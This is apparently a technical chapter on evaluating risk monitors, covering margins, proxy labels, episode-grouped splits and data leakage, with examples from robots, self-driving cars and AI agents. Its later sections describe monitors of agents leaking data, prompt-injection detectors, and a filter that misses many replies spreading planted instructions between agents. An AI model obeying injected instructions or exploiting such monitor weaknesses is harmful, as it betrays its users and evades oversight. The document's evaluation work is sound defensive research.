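Computing the margin first and then observing later runs is a stronger check than a second human opinion. Duan, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *MARGIN* for programs that control simulated robot arms. A language-model agent writes a program for each task, tests it on 15 development scenes and revises it until it does well. Each run is limited to 1,000 control steps. On LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark of 80 tasks, 78 of the final programs succeeded in all 15 scenes. Those 78 programs accounted for 53 of the 73 failures in 4,000 runs on other scenes, and because their development scores were all perfect, the scores could not be used to predict which of them would fail.

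Duan and colleagues therefore looked at how close each program had come to running out of steps. For a program P, the margin is

$$m(P) = \min_{s\,:\,y_s(P)=1} \left(1 - \frac{T_s(P)}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

where s ranges over the development scenes, $y_s(P) = 1$ means that the program succeeded in scene s, $T_s(P)$ is the number of steps it used there, and $T_{\max}$ is 1,000. The formula gives the share of the budget left in the slowest successful run. One program had only 10 steps left in its slowest run, so its margin was 10/1,000, or 0.010. It failed in 5 of 30 new scenes. Another program with a perfect development score but much more room to spare failed in none.

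Across 72 programs with perfect development scores, the margin predicted failures in new scenes with an AUROC of 0.774 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.89). Programs with margins below 0.25, meaning their slowest run took more than 750 steps, failed in 4.00% of new runs, compared with 1.35% for the others. The ratio is 2.97, but its interval runs from 1.03 to 7.85, so the true difference could be negligible or very large.

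A second benchmark, LIBERO-90, supports this result on 90 other tasks. Low-margin programs failed 3.67 times as often, and the AUROC was 0.697, with an interval from 0.567 to 0.811 that also excludes chance. A third, Robosuite, supplied only six programs with perfect development scores. Its AUROC was 0.750, but the interval, from 0.2 to 1, is too wide to show whether that is better than chance.

The low-margin group made up 21% of the LIBERO-Pro programs and 18 of their 41 failures, so the threshold would have missed more than half of the failures. Part of the signal may also reflect task difficulty, since long tasks use more steps and offer more chances to go wrong. Comparing programs within the same group of tasks lowered the AUROC to 0.689. Running out of steps is also one way to fail, so the margin partly predicts that a program will cross the same limit it nearly crossed before.

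To see what happens when the margin improves, Duan and colleagues had the agent rewrite low-margin programs to use fewer steps, for instance by merging movements and removing waypoints that seemed redundant. They accepted a rewrite only if it still succeeded in all 15 development scenes and raised the margin by at least 0.02. They then tested the programs on new scenes. High-step failures are those that ended after at least 950 steps.

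| | High-step failures | Other failures | Change in all failures (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, original | 3.3% | 2.7% | |
| Round 1, rewritten | 0.8% | 4.4% | −0.80 points (−3.27 to +0.87) |
| Round 2, original | 0.8% | 1.7% | |
| Round 2, rewritten | 0.1% | 2.1% | −0.22 points (−0.92 to +0.30) |

The rewritten programs used 11% fewer steps in the first round and about 15% fewer in the second. They hardly ever hit the step limit, but other failures increased, and both intervals for the overall change include zero. The margin is a reasonable guide to which programs need attention, but the evidence doesn't show that raising it makes them more reliable.

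The later outcome in this test is also task failure, not harm, so a rewritten program that makes the robot skip a detour around a glass and break the glass could still count as an improvement.

### Charge left and charge needed

The number of steps left in the budget is easy to interpret after a run has finished, because the robot needs no more of them. During a run, it means little without an estimate of how many steps the rest of the job will take.

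Suppose a depletion label marks every step with a battery charge below 20% as dangerous. It would wrongly mark a robot that has 15% charge but is standing beside its charger. It would miss a robot that has 30% charge but needs 35% for its return trip, and so will be stranded on the way. No fixed threshold would label both correctly, because it would have to be 15% or lower to pass the first robot and above 30% to catch the second.

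The better margin is the charge left minus the charge needed:

$$r_t = b_t - c_t$$

Here $b_t$ is the current charge and $c_t$ is the charge needed to reach the charger from the current position. If the first robot needs 1% to dock, its margin is +14 points. The second robot's margin is −5 points.

On a long trip, a label based on the fixed level can come kilometres too late. Take a drone that uses 1% of its battery per 100 metres and flies straight out from its base with a full charge. After 5 km, it has 50% left and needs 50% to get home. A 20% rule would not mark a step as dangerous until the drone had flown 8 km, when it would need 80% to get home. If a headwind on the way back raised consumption to 1.5% per 100 metres, the drone would have to turn round after 4 km, with 60% left.

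PX4, the autopilot in the drone study, supports both kinds of threshold. According to its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, one failsafe reacts to the battery level alone. Another sends the drone back when its estimated remaining flight time falls to the time needed to return, including climb, descent and landing, plus a safety margin. The operator has to enable this automatic return. With other settings, PX4 only warns that the remaining flight time is low.

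Labelling is difficult because a log normally records $b_t$ but not $c_t$. A developer with a simulator can restart it from a logged state, fly home many times in different winds and record how much charge each return uses. If the average return uses 35% but one in twenty uses more than 42%, then 42% is a sensible reserve for a cautious label. The label still depends on the simulated winds and the return program's route.

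A distance label improves in the same way if we subtract the robot's stopping distance. Ignoring reaction time, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs about 6 cm to stop from 0.5 metres per second, but 2.25 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. The slow robot can easily stop before a wall 1 metre ahead, while the fast one would hit a wall 2 metres ahead.

### From run-to-failure records to capped labels

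When a system runs until it fails, the log shows how much longer it lasted after each step, so the developer doesn't have to estimate its remaining life. Real equipment seldom provides such logs. Saxena (2010), in *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development*, explains that machines that run to failure often have no monitoring instruments, while operators of monitored machines repair them before they fail. NASA therefore used the program C-MAPSS to simulate wear in a large turbofan engine, and the data have become a standard test for methods that predict failures.

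Each simulated engine starts with some initial wear, which then grows roughly exponentially. The data contain one snapshot per flight, or "cycle", with three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. The simulator tracks several operational margins, including how far the fan and compressor are from stalling and how far the exhaust gas is from its temperature limit. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (2013) defines a health index as the smallest of these margins, and the engine "fails" when the index reaches zero. The recorded failure is therefore also a threshold crossing, rather than a simulated breakup or loss of power.

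One part of the dataset, FD001, contains 100 training engines that run to failure, while the records of its test engines stop earlier, as *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) describes. Researchers compute the remaining useful life at each cycle by counting back from the engine's last one. If an engine lasts T cycles, the label at cycle t is

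$$R_t = \min(T - t,\; C)$$

where C is a cap. For an engine that lasts 200 cycles, with C = 125, the label stays at 125 until cycle 75 and then falls by one per flight, reaching 50 at cycle 150. The reason for the cap is that early wear hardly affects the sensors. Without it, the model would have to distinguish an engine with 190 flights left from one with 150 when both look healthy.

Most deep-learning papers on these data cap the countdown at 125, according to *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), but *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Deep Learning Model for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) uses 130. Neither number comes from the engine records. A developer who wants a yes-or-no risk label can then apply a threshold to the countdown, for instance by marking every cycle with 30 or fewer flights left as risky. This is the same as a failure label with a prediction horizon of 30, and the developer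 can change the horizon later because the countdown stays in the log.

The customary score for these data penalises predicting too many flights more than predicting too few, because late maintenance is more dangerous than early maintenance. The penalty is 6.4 points for a prediction 20 flights too high and 3.7 points for one 20 flights too low.

### Changing the threshold

These thresholds are partly arbitrary, so a developer should test how much the results depend on them. This means choosing several defensible values, recomputing the labels and retraining every model from scratch for each value, and comparing the rankings of the models and of the states they score.

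Cheng and Miao (*CruiseBench*, 2026) carried out the part that concerns models. They used N-CMAPSS, a newer version of the engine data based on recorded flight profiles, and kept only the cruise stage of each flight. Of 15 earlier studies they list, 11 did not report what cap they used, if any. Cheng and Miao derived three caps for each of nine subsets. The loosest is the length of the shortest period of abnormal wear in the subset. The middle cap starts the countdown when simulated damage reaches 5% of its final value, and the strict cap starts it at 10%. For the first subset, the caps are 46, 38 and 34 cycles.

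They trained each of four kinds of neural network five times with each cap. The error below is the root mean squared error in cycles, averaged here over the nine subsets.

| Model | Loose cap | Middle cap | Strict cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMixer | 4.56 | 3.46 | 2.98 |
| TCN | 5.18 | 3.89 | 3.36 |
| GRU | 8.16 | 6.68 | 5.01 |
| LSTM | 13.34 | 10.54 | 9.65 |

The average order of the models is the same with every cap. The best model in each of the nine subsets also stays the same, although lower places change in three subsets. In one subset, the GRU drops from second to third with the strict cap, but its error there varies so much between training runs that the change may be due to chance.

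A stricter cap can lower the error without improving the model, because it squeezes the labels into a smaller range. For an engine that lasts 90 cycles, a model that always guessed the average label would have an error of 15.1 with a cap of 46 and 10.4 with a cap of 34. The LSTM's errors on the subset with those caps were 14.6 and 9.9, so it may have learned little more than the average. Cheng and Miao rightly advise against ranking results from different caps together.

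The order of the models was less stable when Cheng and Miao changed the data instead of the cap. With windows from complete flights, including climb and descent, the TCN had a slightly lower error than TSMixer (2.95 versus 3.00). Cheng and Miao also recorded the lowest test-set error from each training run, which makes the reported errors too low, so the order could change under a stricter procedure.

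Changing the distance threshold can change the ranking of states even if the ranking of models stays the same. Suppose one robot is moving along a wall, staying 1.2 metres from it, while another is approaching a doorway from which someone may step out. Over the next 20 steps, the first has a 2% chance of coming within 1 metre of something and a 99% chance of coming within 1.5 metres. For the second, the chances are 30% and 40%. A perfect classifier would rank the robot at the doorway as more dangerous if trained with the 1-metre label, but the robot by the wall if trained with the 1.5-metre label.

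To test for such reversals, a developer can score the same held-out states with each retrained classifier and see which states enter or leave the highest-scoring 5%, or whatever share would make the system stop. Comparing the classifiers' AUROCs is not enough, because changing the label threshold changes which states count as positive. A fairer comparison tests them all against one later event that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as contact with an obstacle.

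## Splitting the data by episode: a robot model whose test set was not held out

A test score is informative only if the test data are new to the classifier. This is easy to get wrong with a simulation log, because each row is almost identical to the one before it. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) found such a mistake in the released code of the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move.

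The network trains on windows of 40 rows, using the first 32 to forecast the last 8. A new window starts at every row, so adjacent windows share 39 rows. The code assigned windows to the training and test sets at random, so most test windows had a near-copy in the training set. The test loss therefore did not measure the network's error on held-out data. The network forecasts motion rather than danger, but a risk classifier trained on windows split this way would have the same problem.

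### What changed when whole episodes stayed out of training

Singh rebuilt the model and checked that its losses and gradients matched the original's exactly. The public data are ten 20-second episodes of a walking robot, stored end to end in one file with no markers between them. Singh found the boundaries by searching for rows where every joint velocity and action was zero, which happens when the simulator resets. Singh then trained the rebuilt model on eight whole episodes and tested it on the other two.

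The rebuilt model's error when predicting one step ahead was 0.075 on its training episodes and 0.12 on the two new ones, 60% higher. The original developers' released model had errors of 0.083 on the same training episodes and 0.085 on the new ones, which suggests that the new episodes are not harder to predict. This comparison is valid only if the released model was trained equally often on both sets, or on neither. Nobody outside the original project can check, because no file records which rows the developers used for training. A list of training episodes saved with the model would have made the check possible.

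Testing on training episodes can also distort how serious a fault looks. The released evaluation code had a second defect, which fed the model each action one step late. Singh reproduced this delay with a longer-trained version of the rebuilt model. The model's one-step error rose by 125% on its training episodes but changed by −1% on the two held-out episodes, with a 95% interval from −6% to +28%. At 100 steps, the error rose by 209% on the training episodes and 17% on the held-out ones. Part of the reason is that the model's error without the delay is much smaller on the training episodes, so a similar amount of added error is a larger percentage increase.

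### Recognising the episode instead of the danger

Suppose a developer splits the delivery robot's 20,000 rows at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. A test row in the middle of an episode has two neighbours, and the probability that both are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The other 96% of these rows have at least one neighbour in the training set.

Neighbouring rows also usually have the same label. With a 20-step horizon, the 2,340 positive rows in the example log form 97 unbroken blocks: 75 from near-violations, 12 from failures and 10 from a low battery. A program that gave each row the label of the row before it would miss only the first row of each block, so its recall would be 96%, compared with 83% for the invented classifier in the first section. Such a program would be useless on a working robot, because the previous row's label depends on events that have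 not happened yet. With a random split, however, a flexible model can do nearly the same thing by copying the label of the most similar training row.

Suppose a developer labels 100 episodes by coin toss, giving all of an episode's rows a 1 for heads or a 0 for tails. The labels have nothing to do with what the robot does. But the episodes differ in their floors, lighting and routes, so a model that can tell them apart can learn each episode's label from its training rows. If the developer splits the rows at random, that model's test AUROC will be close to 1. If each episode is instead kept entirely in the training set or the test set, the training data contains none of the test episodes' labels, and the expected AUROC is 0.5.

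When every step inherits its label from the episode's outcome, the label is also constant within the episode. A random split of rows therefore inflates test scores most for labels of this kind.

The coin toss also works as a check on real data. The developer shuffles the labels among the episodes, so that each episode gets the complete label sequence of another, and runs the whole pipeline again. If the average AUROC over many shuffles is well above 0.5, the score reflects something other than danger. The cause may be episode identity or the step number, since shuffling whole sequences preserves patterns such as positive labels near the end of an episode. The step-number baseline from the section on robot failures distinguishes between these explanations.

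One shuffle is not enough, because AUROC varies widely by chance when the test set has few episodes. If the test set has 20 episodes, ten with each label, and the model gives all rows of an episode the same score, the AUROC of a useless model has a standard deviation of 0.13, so a result of 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance. Treating the 4,000 test rows as independent would give a standard deviation of 0.009 and make 0.7 look like overwhelming evidence that the model works.

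### Grouped cross-validation

An episode-grouped split puts all rows of an episode on the same side. With few episodes, a single split wastes data, and its result depends heavily on which episodes land in the test set. Grouped cross-validation tests every episode once instead:

1. Give every row its episode number.
2. Deal the episodes into five folds, spreading the failed episodes evenly.
3. Set one fold aside for testing. The other four are the training groups.
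4. Split the training groups again, by episode, into an inner training part and a validation part. For each candidate setting, such as a model size or a number of training rounds, compute the scaling constants from the inner training part, fit the model there and score the validation part.
5. Choose the setting with the best validation result, and choose the alarm threshold from its validation scores.
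6. Recompute the scaling constants and refit the model on all the training groups, using the chosen setting.
7. Score the test fold once with the threshold fixed, and store each score with its episode number.
8. Return to step 3 with the next fold until every episode has a test score. Then compute the results, with intervals from resampling whole episodes.

Spreading the failures evenly in step 2 matters when they are rare. The example log has 12 failed episodes out of 100. Assigning episodes to five folds of 20 purely at random leaves at least one fold with no failures about 27% of the time, and recall for failures is undefined in such a fold.

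Steps 4 and 5 keep the test fold out of every decision. Computing the scaling constants from all the data usually does little harm, but using test results to choose the threshold or the number of training rounds, as Cheng and Miao in effect did, can do serious harm. Rebalancing the classes also belongs inside the training groups, because some methods create extra positives by blending existing rows. If a developer uses such a method before splitting the data, a training row can be made partly from a test row.

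The threshold has to come from validation episodes because a model's scores on its own training rows are more extreme than its scores on new ones. A threshold that separates the classes well in training may therefore miss many dangers once the model is in use.

For the intervals in step 8, a program draws episodes at random with replacement, keeps all rows of each drawn episode, recomputes the AUROC and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. A combined AUROC compares rows scored by different models. If one fold's model gives higher scores overall, the combined ranking gets worse even when each model ranks its own fold well, so the AUROC for each fold is worth reporting too.

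### How much evidence the rows contain

Rows from the same episode repeat much of the same information. For an average over rows, such as the share of rows that the classifier flags, a standard formula gives the number of independent rows that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Here n is the total number of rows, m is the number of rows per episode, and r is the correlation between two rows of the same episode. The formula follows from the variance of the average, which is σ²/n for n independent rows that each have variance σ². Correlation within episodes multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, so dividing n by that factor gives the equivalent number of independent rows.

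For the delivery robot, n = 20,000 and m = 200. If r = 0.5, the factor is 100.5 and the log contains about as much information as 199 independent rows.

| Log | Rows | r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes of 200 rows | 20,000 | 0.5 | 199 |
| Same episodes, recorded ten times as often | 200,000 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 200 episodes of 200 rows | 40,000 | 0.5 | 398 |
| 100 episodes of 200 rows | 20,000 | 0.1 | 957 |
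| 100 episodes of 200 rows | 20,000 | 1 | 100 |

Recording more often adds almost no information, while running more episodes adds information in proportion to their number. The last row applies to inherited labels, which never vary within an episode. The formula assumes that any two rows of an episode are equally correlated. In a real log, neighbouring rows are more alike than distant ones, so r is an average over all pairs. For an AUROC, the resampling method above is the better guide.

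For rare events, even the number of episodes overstates how much evidence there is. The log contains 12 failures. If a classifier gave a warning before every one of them, its observed recall would be 100%, but the 95% interval for its true recall would still extend down to 74%.

Singh met this limit several times. One claim was that the world model forecasts better over long periods if it trains on its own multi-step predictions instead of only on single steps. To test this, the reproduction used five folds of two episodes each, so every episode was held out once. Over 368 steps, the error with single-step training was 5.9 times as large, and multi-step training had the lower error in all ten episodes. If the two methods were equally good, the probability that either one would do better in all ten episodes would be 2/2¹⁰, or 0.002. The original pair of held-out episodes provided only four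 independent stretches of data, for which the smallest possible probability is 2/2⁴, or 0.125, however large the difference in error is.

For forecasts one step ahead, the result seemed to reverse when Singh compared errors across 300 short, non-overlapping pieces of the episodes. The single-step method had slightly lower error, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. But the pieces were not 300 independent tests, because many came from the same episode. In a comparison by episode, the single-step method had lower error in only six of the ten, and the p-value was 0.20.

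Treating different sensors as independent can mislead even more. For one version of the model, the predicted uncertainty rose with the actual error in all 45 quantities that describe the robot's state. If these were 45 separate coin tosses, the probability of this would be about 6 in 100 trillion. But the quantities depend on one another, and errors grow with time in every forecast. When Singh matched each forecast's uncertainty with the errors of a different forecast, an average of 43.8 of the 45 relationships were still positive. The corrected p-value was 0.56, and Singh withdrew the figure given in an earlier draft.

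### When one scene produces hundreds of episodes

Splitting by episode is not always enough, because a simulator can run the same situation many times with small random changes. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* when they tested RiskMonitor, a classifier that estimates whether a self-driving car's planned path will cause a collision. Its inputs are "tokens", the lists of numbers that the planning network uses to represent the car's plan and each nearby road user. A second version, RiskMonitor-G, also uses the distances between the plan and the predicted paths of other road users.

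Part of the test used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages dangerous encounters and renders what the car's cameras would show. The data contained 28,025 samples from 2,439 runs of only 20 staged encounters, built on 14 recorded street scenes. Most encounters had 90 runs and four had about 250. If a developer randomly put 80% of the runs in training and 20% in the test set, each test run would have about 70 or more runs of the same encounter in training. Splitting by encounter would still leak street scenes between the training and test sets, because some scenes appear in more than one encounter. One scene supplied a frontal, a side and a stationary encounter.

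Xiong and colleagues therefore split the data by scene. They divided the 14 scenes into five folds, used three for training, one for choosing when to stop training, and one for testing, and then rotated the roles. This precaution was justified because their plots of the tokens show separate clusters for different scenes and types of encounter. A network that reads these tokens could recognise a scene, which would help because some encounters lead to far more collisions than others.

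Even with 28,025 samples, the AUROC estimate was imprecise. The version that reads only tokens had an AUROC of 0.776, with a 95% interval from 0.625 to 0.877 when Xiong and colleagues resampled whole scenes. That interval is 0.25 wide, which is what about 50 independent samples would give. If all 28,025 samples were independent, it would be about 0.01 wide. In a separate test on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, the same design had only 4,650 samples from the same planner, but they came from 150 scenes that could be resampled. The AUROC there was 0.824, and the interval, from 0.777 to 0.864, was about a third as wide.

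More scenes also made it possible to compare methods. On nuScenes, RiskMonitor-G beat a simple rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps the predicted positions of other road users. Its AUROC was 0.117 higher, with an interval from 0.083 to 0.151. In the simulator it was 0.074 higher, but the interval ran from −0.009 to 0.144, so 14 scenes were too few to tell which method was better.

Choosing an alarm threshold was just as uncertain. For each fold, Xiong and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the share of dangerous samples flagged minus the share of harmless ones flagged on the validation scenes. For the overlap rule, the five thresholds were 0.001, 0.003, 0.019, 0.371 and 0.645. The rule involves no training and was the same in every fold, so the thresholds differed only because the validation scenes did. One validation fold contained a single scene.

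The alarms still reduced collisions in scenes that the monitors had not seen. Xiong and colleagues made the simulated car brake to a standstill at the first alarm. The collision rate fell from 63.9% to 26.5% with the token-only monitor, 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G and 33.3% with the overlap rule. The token-only monitor did better than RiskMonitor-G in frontal encounters, where 43.6% of runs ended in a collision compared with 55.6%, but there were only five such encounters. Every encounter in the simulator was dangerous by design, so the experiment could not measure the harm from needless braking in ordinary traffic.

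### Repeated tasks and repeated templates

The same issue arises with software agents. *SafetyDrift*, whose labelling rules the first section described, is a monitor that predicts when an office-style AI agent will leak data or break another safety rule. The agent attempted 40 scenarios, each with its own files and instructions, 5 to 10 times each. *SafetyDrift* assigned 285 of the 357 runs to training and 72 to testing. Both parts had the same mix of task categories and violations, but the description of the split does not mention keeping a scenario's runs together. If runs were assigned at random, a test run from a scenario with nine runs would have only about a 1 in 400,000 chance of having none of the other eight in training.

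The overlap may do little damage for this monitor because it does not store details of individual scenarios. It sorts each moment of a run into one of five risk levels, counts how often agents in a task category move from one level to another, and uses these frequencies to compute the probability of a violation within the next few steps. A neural network that took the file names as input could benefit much more from the overlap.

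Task category explains most of the result. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs. Only 6 of the 157 runs in the two technical categories did. A rule that flags every run in the first two categories, regardless of what the agent does, would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and flag 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). On its 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. The monitor raised its alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, but the category rule could raise them before the first step.

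Splitting by scenario would show whether these category rates hold for tasks outside the experiment. The finding that communication tasks always end in a violation is based on ten scenarios, which is much less evidence than 100 runs suggest. *SafetyDrift* also compared 19 runs by a second language model with the first model's runs on the same scenarios and found similar violation rates. This is some evidence that the pattern holds for another agent, though the sample is small and the tasks were not new.

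Text written by a language model can contain less obvious repetition. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) built a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs for training detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or web page. A single language model wrote all the runs, each set in a small fictional world with a named user, an organisation and a list of contacts.

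Two runs with different numbers can still follow the same template, with the names changed. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a detector can score well by memorising the template. It can also learn to react to a fictional company's name if that company appears mainly in runs with an attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured how concentrated the templates were and how much the identities leaked, and they provide evaluation protocols to guard against memorisation.

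Their simplest detector, a logistic regression on surface features, caught 55% of attacks overall. It caught 88% of those in which the agent followed the attacker to the end of the run, but only 8% of those in which the agent returned to its proper task after a step or two. This suggests that some attacks are much easier to detect than others. If a detector's score rose sharply on the easy attacks after a split by run, part of the gain could come from templates the detector had seen in training. Holding out whole templates would test this.

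### Matching the split to the claim

The right unit to split by depends on what will be new when the classifier is used. Each split in the table below holds out every row from the listed unit.

| Unit held out | What training and test data can still share | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Row | Episodes, with near-copies of most test rows | The classifier can fill gaps in episodes it has already seen |
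| Episode | Scenarios, policy and simulator | It predicts the proxy label in new runs of familiar scenarios |
| Scenario or seed | Policy and simulator | It predicts the label in new scenarios of the same kind |
| Policy | Simulator, and often scenarios | It predicts the label when a different program controls the robot |
| Simulator | Assumptions common to both simulators | It does not depend on the physics or graphics of one simulator |

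A seed is the number from which a simulator generates its random choices, such as where to put the obstacles. If a developer runs seed 17 with three versions of a robot's control program, the three episodes can have the same layout, in which case they belong in the same fold.

A split that holds out one unit, such as the policy, can still have others, such as scenarios, in both the training and test sets. To claim that a classifier works for a new policy in new scenarios, the developer has to test on episodes in which both are new, and leave out of training every episode that has either the test policy or a test scenario. This can exclude much of the data. With four policies and 40 scenarios, holding out one policy and ten scenarios leaves 90 of the 160 combinations for training and ten for testing, while the other 60 belong to neither set.

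A monitor can perform much worse when the policy changes. The SAFE monitor did no better than chance on a new robot model, and splitting the data by episode alone would not have revealed this.

Results from several settings do not test transfer if a separate classifier was trained for each. RiskMonitor-G reached an AUROC of 0.90 on real drives and 0.87 in the simulator with the same planner, but Xiong and colleagues trained it separately for each. The results therefore show that the method works in both settings, but not that a monitor trained in one would work in the other.

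A split can also be stricter than the intended use requires. Suppose a delivery robot will spend years in one hospital, and its developers can collect data there first. The corridor layout will be the same in use, so the classifier may legitimately learn that a certain corner is dangerous. Holding out entire hospitals would probably understate how well it will do. Training on earlier weeks and testing on later ones matches the intended use better, and also shows whether performance declines as the hospital changes. If the manufacturer then wants to sell the robot to other hospitals, that score doesn't show how well the classifier will work there, so the developers need to split the data by hospital.

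The number of groups also limits what can be learned from holding groups out. A developer with data from three hospitals can hold out each in turn, but this gives only three results, and logging more data at the same hospitals will show little about how results vary between hospitals.

### Leaks that a grouped split leaves in place

Splitting the data by episode does not remove inputs that contain information from the future. Suppose the delivery robot's log has a column for the smallest distance to an obstacle during the trip, which a script fills in at the end and copies to every row. Training and test episodes both have this column, so a classifier that uses it will score very well on the test episodes, even though the value does not exist until a real trip is over.

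Smoothing can cause the same problem less visibly. To remove sensor noise, a developer might replace each distance with the average of the current reading, the two before it and the two after it. The input at step 70 then includes distances from steps 71 and 72, and the label at step 70 depends on those distances too. Averaging the current reading and the four before it would avoid this.

Misaligned columns can also distort test results. In the walking-robot data, each row stores a state with the action that led to it, so the robot's next action is in the following row. The released evaluation paired states and actions incorrectly, which deprived the released model of information and raised its one-step error by 55%. The opposite mistake could make a risk classifier look better than it is. If the developer accidentally paired each state with an action from several steps later, an emergency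 stop in the action column would reveal that danger had appeared by then.

A good check is to replay an episode one step at a time, give the classifier only the data that would have arrived by then, and compare its scores with those from the stored table. Xiong and colleagues did something similar for their braking test. They saved the inputs that the monitor received in the simulator and scored them again afterwards. The largest difference was about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. A developer who finds larger differences should look for inputs that the table contains but the live system doesn't have yet.

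Grouping also fails if the episode boundaries are wrong. In the walking-robot file, the column meant to mark the end of each episode contained only zeros, so 352 of the 9,961 windows joined the end of one episode to the start of the next. With the two episodes Singh held out, windows spanning four of the nine boundaries would have put test rows in the training set.

Singh also tested whether such windows damage the model, using only boundaries between training episodes. Adding 195 such windows raised the training loss by 22%, but the model's forecasts did not get worse in any of 32 comparisons and improved in nine. A developer checking the model's accuracy could therefore miss the leak.

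Missing episode boundaries can also make the risk labels wrong. With a 20-step horizon, the labelling script would search past the end of one episode into the next. If the next episode began with a near-violation, the script would label the last steps of a safe delivery as 1.

### A sound split with a questionable label

No split can correct a badly chosen label, for instance one that a formula computes from the same measurements that the classifier reads.

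RiskMonitor is a good example because it splits its data so carefully. Xiong and colleagues describe the task as estimating collision risk, but they count a sample as a collision if the planned path comes within 1 metre of another road user. The calculation also aligns the boxes around vehicles with fixed axes, whichever way the vehicles face, and uses the plan from before the planner's final collision-avoidance step. On nuScenes, 8.09% of the samples for the planner UniAD count as collisions under this definition. UniAD's standard evaluation, which checks the finished plan for actual overlap, finds collisions in 0.61% of plans at the three-second mark.

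The two percentages cover slightly different sets of samples, but a gap of this size means most positives are plans the standard evaluation would count as collision-free. Like the delivery robot's half-metre rule, the label does not separate dangerous close passes from harmless ones.

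## Agreement with the label and agreement with the danger: a text filter for AI agents

RiskMonitor's one-metre rule at least measures distance, which is obviously related to collisions. The test labels for DonkeyRail, a public text filter for AI agents, match the results of a check for one fixed phrase.

DonkeyRail is a filter meant to stop planted instructions from spreading between agents. One agent's reply can become another's input, so an instruction hidden in an email may reach many agents. The filter compares each reply with the records the agent retrieved, using three standard measures of text overlap, and raises an alarm if the combined score is too high. Xiao (2026) rebuilt the filter in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* and confirmed an AUROC of 0.998 on its 2,995 stored test messages. A message in that set is labeled "infected" if and only if it contains the phrase.

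To measure spreading directly, Xiao passed replies along chains of three email agents. A reply counted as spreading if the next two agents both carried out the planted instruction to do a harmless sum. This label did not depend on the phrase or the filter's score. Xiao also collected legitimate replies, many of them to users who had asked the agent to quote a record or reuse a template. Only one of the two language models tested produced any spreading replies, and the results below are for that model.

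| Positives | Negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,495 messages with the phrase | 1,500 without it | 0.998 |
| 13 spreading replies, earlier experiment | 59 other replies to planted instructions | 0.790 |
| 19 spreading replies, main experiment | 53 other replies to planted instructions | 0.716 |
| 13 spreading replies, earlier experiment | 192 legitimate replies | 0.408 |
| 19 spreading replies, main experiment | 192 legitimate replies | 0.644 |

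Pooling the two experiments gives 0.761 against the other replies to planted instructions and 0.527 against replies to legitimate ones. With 19 positives, the standard error is about 0.07 if every reply is independent, and probably larger because the two experiments reused the same planted messages.

The comparison with legitimate replies also depends on which requests the test includes, because copied text overlaps heavily with its source and so gets high scores. Two-thirds of the legitimate requests in the earlier experiment asked for copied text, compared with half in the main one. At the default threshold in the main experiment, the filter caught 11 of the 19 spreading replies and flagged 70 of the 192 legitimate ones. Quotations and reused templates accounted for 68 of these false alarms, and none came from ordinary acknowledgements. Xiao then raised the threshold until no legitimate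 reply in a separate calibration set was flagged. On new request templates, the filter still flagged 15 legitimate replies and caught only one spreading reply.

Both the label and the messages changed between the 0.998 and the 0.716, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the label alone. None of the new replies contain the phrase, so an AUROC against the phrase is undefined for them, and nobody recorded whether the old messages made later agents act. Separating the two effects would require both labels on the same messages.

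Xiao also found an error in the published false-alarm rates. The original code estimated them by interpolating between points on a curve instead of counting the alarms at the chosen threshold. For one version of the filter, the published rate was 50%, but a direct count gave 23 false alarms in 1,500 messages, or 1.5%. The error did not affect the AUROC.

### A perfect proxy score is compatible with any target score

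Xiao proves that a high AUROC against a proxy label does not, by itself, guarantee any minimum AUROC against the target. The proof concerns a single population in which every case has a score f, a proxy label C and a target label B. It assumes what Xiao calls criterion contamination, which has three conditions:

- The test uses C as its label.
- The score never falls as some surface measure, such as text overlap, rises, and that measure is positively correlated with C.
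- C and B sometimes differ.

The proof constructs a population that meets these conditions. Each case has two independent random numbers, S and U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The classifier's score is S, and the proxy label is 1 when S is above 1/2. Every proxy positive therefore scores higher than every proxy negative, so the proxy AUROC is 1.

For any number a with 0 ≤ a < 1, let B equal C when U ≤ a and the opposite of C otherwise. Half of all cases are dangerous whatever the value of a. A dangerous case scores in the upper half with probability a, and a harmless case with probability 1 − a. If we draw one of each, there are four possibilities for which halves their scores fall in.

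| Dangerous case | Harmless case | Probability | Chance of correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half | Lower half | a² | 1 |
| Upper half | Upper half | a(1 − a) | 1/2 |
| Lower half | Lower half | a(1 − a) | 1/2 |
| Lower half | Upper half | (1 − a)² | 0 |

The target AUROC is therefore

$$a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}a(1-a) = a$$

With a = 0.7, the target AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. With a = 0, it is 0, although the score, the proxy label and the proxy AUROC of 1 are unchanged. Setting a = 1 would make B and C identical, which breaks the third condition, so Xiao treats a = 1 separately and calls a case dangerous when S is above 3/4. The target AUROC is then 1, even though the two labels differ on a quarter of the cases.

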